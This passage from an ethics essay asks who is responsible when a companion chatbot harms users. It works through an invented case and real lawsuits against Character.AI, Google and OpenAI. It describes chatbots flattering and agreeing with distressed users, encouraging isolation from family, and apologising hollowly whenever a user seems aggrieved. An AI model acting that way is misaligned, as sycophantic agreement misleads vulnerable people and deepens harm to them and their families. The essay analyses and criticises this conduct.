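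That is difficult when each contribution is tiny. Suppose the app wrongly agrees with users in 10% of test conversations, and the company allows any change that raises this figure by less than two percentage points. If ten engineers each make a change that raises it by one point, every change passes and the figure doubles to 20%. No engineer broke the rule, so most of the blame belongs to whoever wrote it without limiting the total increase. OpenAI's GPT-4o update went wrong in a similar way, because it combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when tested separately.

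### Blame need not add up to 100%

A company doesn't reduce its own blame just by showing that other people contributed to the harm. If two men push a stranger's car over a cliff and the police catch one of them, he is no less guilty when they learn about the other a week later. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point when he denied that responsibility is like a bucket, with less left for one person after another has taken some. Mara's request does reduce the company's blame a little, because she accepted part of what followed. If her sister could have phoned and didn't, that doesn't reduce it at all.

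Shares of compensation do have to add up to the total loss. Suppose a court values Mara's losses at $100,000 and assigns 60% to the developer, 25% to a separate deployer and 15% to Mara, and the deployer has gone bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, Mara receives $60,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect $85,000 from the developer, which then has to try to recover $25,000 from the deployer. The choice of rule determines who bears the loss when a wrongdoer can't pay. It seems fairer for the developer to bear it, because it chose to do business with the deployer and Mara may never have known about either company's arrangements.

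### The company and the people in it

One way to deal with the problem of many hands is to blame the company itself. The philosopher Christian List, partly in work with Philip Pettit, argues that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. They consider a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and weigh what is at stake, and controls what it does. Most companies meet these conditions, unlike a crowd at a bus stop.

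A company's decision can also differ from what most of its decision-makers think. For example, three managers might agree to release an app only if its tests were adequate and the complaints from early users were false alarms.

| | Were the tests adequate? | Were the complaints false alarms? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
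| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on the reasons and follows the results, it releases the app, even though two of its three managers think it shouldn't. Ben and Carla can truthfully say that the release went against their judgement. We may still blame the company, because it chose this way of deciding and acted on the outcome.

But Ben and Carla are still partly responsible, because each of them could see where the vote was leading and could have asked for a delay. If we blamed only the company, managers could make reckless decisions together and let shareholders pay for them. So we need to blame the company and also ask which individuals had the authority to stop the release, and what they knew when they didn't use it.

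### Everyone in the chain

In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) spreads responsibility much more widely. She builds on Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share a responsibility to find and discuss the problems their actions create together, and on Iris Marion Young, who wrote about clothes made in sweatshops. Young observed that when we look only for someone to punish, each person can plead ignorance, blame an employer or say that competition left no choice. She argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares a duty to change it, and that how much each person must do depends on their power and position. Even exploited workers share this duty, since they know the system well and have the strongest reason to change it, though they may need help from others.

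This makes sense as a duty to act, but using it to assign blame would be cruel. After she recovers, Mara might have good reason to tell a regulator what happened, because few people know as much about it, but she doesn't owe anyone an apology for having been ill.

Data workers are in a similar position. Buddeberg draws on fieldwork by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, who found annotators working extremely long hours on very short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level. A rater who preferred the more soothing of two replies could hardly have known that his choice would help train an app for Mara, and he couldn't have changed the instructions. The company that bought his ratings owes him better conditions, regardless of what it owes Mara.

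Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, offer a more practical division, in which model developers, application developers and users each answer for their own contribution. A model's developer supplies documentation and test results, the business that rents the model relies on them by contract, and independent auditors check the claims. Percy and d'Avila Garcez include users because users help shape what a system does and sometimes deliberately misuse it, but they insist that this doesn't shift blame away from developers.

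Under this scheme, much of the blame moves to the deployer if it ignored a warning from Mara's developer about long conversations. But contributions that look acceptable separately can be dangerous together. For example, a model that follows instructions faithfully and a setting that turns off disagreement may each be fine alone, but dangerous in combination for a user in despair. Someone has to test the combination, most obviously the deployer, because it assembles the app.

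### Answering for what you have made

A mother whose small son breaks a neighbour's window will usually apologise and pay for the glass, even if she was watching him as carefully as anyone could. In a 2022 paper, the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals are similarly morally entangled with the systems they design, so they ought to take responsibility for the harm those systems do even when they aren't to blame.

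Maximilian Kiener, in another 2022 paper, asks whether people can take responsibility just by saying so, as they can give permission by saying "yes". He thinks we can't make ourselves blameworthy this way, but we can make ourselves answerable, before or after the harm. An executive could announce that she will personally answer questions about anything the app tells its users, but she takes little responsibility if she then refers every question to the lawyers.

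These ideas are most useful where nobody was at fault, as when the app used a nickname that happened to give Mara a panic attack. The developer could still explain what happened, help her and stop the app from using the name. But the same ideas may make it too easy for careless companies to avoid admitting fault. A company that ignored a dozen reports of harm would much rather say "We take full responsibility", which sounds generous, than admit that it was reckless.

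### When blaming the user protects the system

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", pointed out that a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, whereas a moral one protects the technology by putting the blame on the person closest to it. Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe a therapist who oversees several chatbots and takes over when software flags a reply. The therapist can't follow every conversation but will be held responsible if something goes wrong. A reviewer with five minutes for each alarming chat would be just as exposed to blame.

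Blaming a user belongs in this category when she had little power over what went wrong and the blame spares those who had more. Elish wrote mainly about people such as pilots, who were at least supposed to be in charge of a machine. Mara controlled only her own messages. Saying that she "steered" the app into agreeing about her sister treats her as its operator, even though she couldn't see its instructions or training, or know how likely it was to agree.

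It would be different if Mara had tricked the app after it had refused her a dozen times, because she would then have controlled the part that failed. The person closest to the harm can also deserve some of the blame without deserving all of it, as the safety driver did in the Uber crash.

### Google, the founders and Sam Altman

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her untested allegations about Google and the founders. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with specialised computing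 power, and in August 2024, after Sewell's death, paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the company's model and bring both founders back.

Google said that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Judge Anne Conway kept Google in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged both that it made a component of the app and took a substantial part in integrating it, and that it knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. Conway noted that it wouldn't be enough for Character Technologies to have used similar technology that Google had made public, or for Google to have provided routine services. Liability for helping a wrongdoer also requires actual knowledge. To show this, Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of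 LaMDA.

This fits the idea that each party answers for its own contribution, and it sensibly limits responsibility. A researcher who publishes a method shouldn't answer for every app that uses it. A company has much more to explain if it judges a system too risky for its own customers and then gives tailored help to people releasing something similar. The 2024 deal can't have contributed to Sewell's death, but it could affect who ought to help make amends, since Google gained from the technology.

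The founders stayed in the case for a narrower reason. They argued that a Florida court had no power over them, and Conway rejected their motion so that Garcia could look for evidence, but allowed them to raise the point again after 90 days. The Tech Justice Law Project went further than the order when it announced that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction because of their personal involvement.

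Garcia alleged that the founders had personally coded much of the model and that the Google deal left behind "a shell of a company". If she was right, blaming only the company would have achieved little, because the people who knew most had moved elsewhere. The law normally shields shareholders from a company's debts, which encourages people to start businesses. That shield limits who has to pay but doesn't affect whether a founder who overrode a warning acted badly. On Goetze's view, that founder stays entangled with the model wherever he works next.

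The Raines named Sam Altman in their suit, and Florida has done the same. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it harmed users. Of the ten counts listed in The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, two are for negligence and one is for fraudulent misrepresentation. If Altman read such warnings and overruled them, naming him is fair. If they never reached him, it matters more whether he should have set up a way for them to do so. But people can unfairly blame the most famous person in a company, as they can the person nearest the harm, and being chief executive doesn't by itself prove that Altman made any particular decision.

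### Why the app can't apologise for the company

If Mara complained to her app, it would probably apologise at once, and movingly. Magnus, Buccella, and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that such an apology is worth very little. Someone who apologises accepts blame towards the person they wronged and undertakes to behave differently, rather than just reporting a fact. They argue that a chatbot has no intentions to commit and no settled plans to change, and may not even keep a record of the conversation.

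They consider whether it could be useful to pretend that a chatbot has apologised. Pretending that it makes assertions can help us learn about the world, such as when a train leaves, but pretending that it is sorry tells us only about an imaginary character. They allow that this might change if a future chatbot apologised only when it had really made a mistake, and more strongly for worse mistakes, since the apology would then carry information.

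Current chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user seems aggrieved, whether or not they did anything wrong, so the app's apology to Mara would be one more case of mirroring. It might also do harm. Research that Magnus and colleagues cite suggests that apologies help to keep customers' trust after a chatbot fails, so Mara could come to trust the app again even though it hasn't changed.

Unlike the app, a company can accept blame, pay compensation and change the product. Magnus and colleagues list twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith associates with the most serious kind of apology. The table applies five of them to Mara.

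| What a full apology does | Empty version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the facts | "Some users had a difficult experience" | "For three weeks our app agreed that you were a burden" |
| Accepts responsibility | "The AI made a mistake" | "We let your instruction apply without exceptions" |
| Names the real harm | Regrets the app's tone | Regrets encouraging her to avoid her sister |
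| Reaches the person wronged | A post on the company's blog | A letter to Mara, and another to her sister |
| Commits to reform | "We take safety seriously" | A date for the change and a promise to publish tests |

Smith's list also includes sorrow and guilt, which a company may be unable to feel. Its apology can still have value, because he treats the list as an ideal to measure apologies against. Mara might reasonably care more about whether the company kept its promise than about whether anyone there felt guilty. Lawyers often advise against frank apologies because a court may treat them as admissions. That is an understandable reason to delay, but a company that never says what it did has chosen to put protecting its money ahead of her interests.

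### What a settlement leaves unanswered

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The Florida court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The other families had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the settlement terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen*, 2026).

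We can't treat a settlement as a confession. Suppose a company thinks it has a 20% chance of losing $50 million at trial and would spend $5 million on lawyers. It expects a trial to cost

0.2 × $50 million + $5 million = $15 million

so it would save money by settling for anything less, even if it were sure that it had done nothing wrong. A guilty company with the same odds would make the same calculation.

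Garcia's case settled before a verdict, so no jury decided whether the app contributed to her son's death, what Google knew, or how much the founders controlled. Outsiders can't tell whether the settlement included an apology or a change to the product, or how the defendants divided the payment. Other developers have learned that such cases can cost money, but not which design decision was at fault.

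None of this is a reason to criticise a family for settling. A trial can take years, and lawyers for the other side would have gone through a dead boy's private messages in public. Garcia had no duty to endure that for everyone else's benefit. If the public needs answers, a regulator or an independent investigator should get them.

Some questions are also for the company alone to answer. Tech Justice Law quotes Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, asking "So what is the purpose of engaging with children?" OpenAI would still owe him an answer, however much money it paid him.

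### The states' suits over promises of safety

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately but share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to build dependence.

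A false assurance is a different wrong from a harmful reply. OpenAI's staff chose the company's public statements, so we can hold the company responsible for them without deciding whether a language model can be an author. The states may also be able to show that an assurance was misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. An assurance also affects how we judge other people. A father who reads that an app is suitable for 13-year-olds may stop supervising his son's use of it. If the company knew the app was unsuitable, blaming the father for not watching would also shift the company's blame onto him.

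Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports OpenAI's reply that no system is perfect and that it has protections for teenagers. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects a chatbot never to fail, but it answers a charge of misleading parents only if OpenAI was equally frank with them about the failures.

Oregon followed on 17 November. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) announced a claim for $2.035 billion, accusing the company of endangering children and lying to parents. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) adds that the state also wants stronger safeguards. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT for Teens failed to alert parents when young users asked about suicide or eating disorders, and that OpenAI often doesn't confirm a parent's consent. The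 attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no particular incident in Oregon led to the suit. OpenAI repeated that it would work with experts on further safeguards, and said it was committed to policies for the whole industry and "not just one company".

The states have yet to prove any of these allegations. California also sued OpenAI that week, but *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) concerns cybersecurity incidents, so it shouldn't be counted with the others.

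### Explaining, paying, redesigning and withdrawing

Disclosure has to come before most other amends. Until the company hands over the conversation, the hidden instructions and its earlier reports of harm, nobody can say what it should apologise for. It should also warn other users who chose the same setting, as a carmaker would warn everyone who bought a car with the same faulty brakes. An explanation goes beyond disclosure by giving reasons, such as why a manager thought that "never argue" needed no exceptions.

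Compensation is awkward when only some of the injured users owe their injury to the app. In the earlier invented example, 600 users had a crisis and constant agreement accounted for 100 of those crises, but nobody could say which. Suppose each crisis cost $60,000. If every user has to prove that the app was probably the cause, all 600 lose and the company pays nothing for $6 million of harm. If it pays each of them a sixth of their loss, it pays

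600 × $10,000 = $6 million

which is exactly the harm it caused. The drawback is that 500 people receive money for a crisis they would have had anyway, while the other 100 get much less than they lost. That still seems better than letting the company keep the $6 million, at least when it could have avoided the risk.

Outsiders can check whether the company kept its promise to redesign the app by rerunning Mara's conversation on the new version. If the old version supported her staying away from her sister in 900 of 1,000 runs and the new one does so in 850, the company has changed the app very little.

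Withdrawal can be as small as suspending "never argue" for conversations about family and treatment, which deprives users of little if the reports of harm turn out to be wrong. Withdrawing the whole app is much more serious because people who depend on a companion could be badly hurt if it suddenly disappeared. They would need notice, a copy of their conversations and help finding other support. A company can also withdraw a product from one group, as Character.AI did in late 2025 when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

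A company may have options besides keeping a chatbot or scrapping it. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the chat format is a choice, and they recommend more tools for specific tasks. A tool that reminded Mara about appointments and helped her write to people she trusted would have had few chances to agree that she was a burden. But it wouldn't have kept her company at night, which may have been what she wanted most.

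### Dividing responsibility for Mara

The table assumes that the developer rented its model to a separate deployer, and that neither had received reports of similar cases. If one company was both developer and deployer, it takes both shares of the responsibility.

| Party | Blame | What it owes now | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most of it | An explanation, a large part of the compensation, and retraining | It made approval a likely answer and could have tested long conversations |
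| Deployer | A large part, and most of it if the developer had warned it | An apology, compensation and exceptions to "never argue" | It offered the app to people in distress and could have tested the finished product |
| Executives who approved the release | Substantial if they had warnings or avoided asking for them | Answers in person | They could have delayed it |
| Engineers | Little, unless they hid results | An honest account to investigators | None of them controlled the combined effect |
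| Raters | None | Nothing | They compared replies without knowing how companies would use them |
| Maker of an earlier model | Little, if it was open about the model's faults | Whatever it knows about them | It had no control over the finished app |
| Author of a character Mara borrowed | Little, unless the character was meant to isolate people | A correction to the character | The company's model still produced most of the behaviour |
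| Investors | Little, unless they pressed for more use despite warnings | Support for a costly redesign | They had influence but didn't run the app |
| Mara | Some for hurting her sister, less if she was already ill, and none for her own illness | Perhaps an explanation to her sister | She made the decision, with poor information |
| Her sister and clinicians | None, unless they ignored clear signs | Ordinary care for Mara | They didn't know what the app was telling her |
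| Regulators | Depends on what they knew and could do | Rules that cover gradual harm | Only they can bind every company |
| The app | None | Nothing | It can't answer for itself or make amends |

Any percentages would be rough, and they should differ between the harms. The 15% the imaginary court assigned to Mara might be reasonable for the break with her sister, which she chose after asking the app not to object. It would be too high for her hospital stay, because she never asked for support in stopping treatment. The companies also have a better case for paying less towards the hospital bill, since the app's link to her stay is weaker.

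If the developer had already received the 12 reports and changed nothing, it would be much more to blame, and so would every manager who had read them. Mara's share of the compensation should then shrink, even though her conduct was the same, because a court has to compare it with theirs.

The companies owe Mara's sister a separate apology, because she lost contact with Mara and never used the app or agreed to its terms. They shouldn't make that apology depend on whether Mara accepts a settlement.
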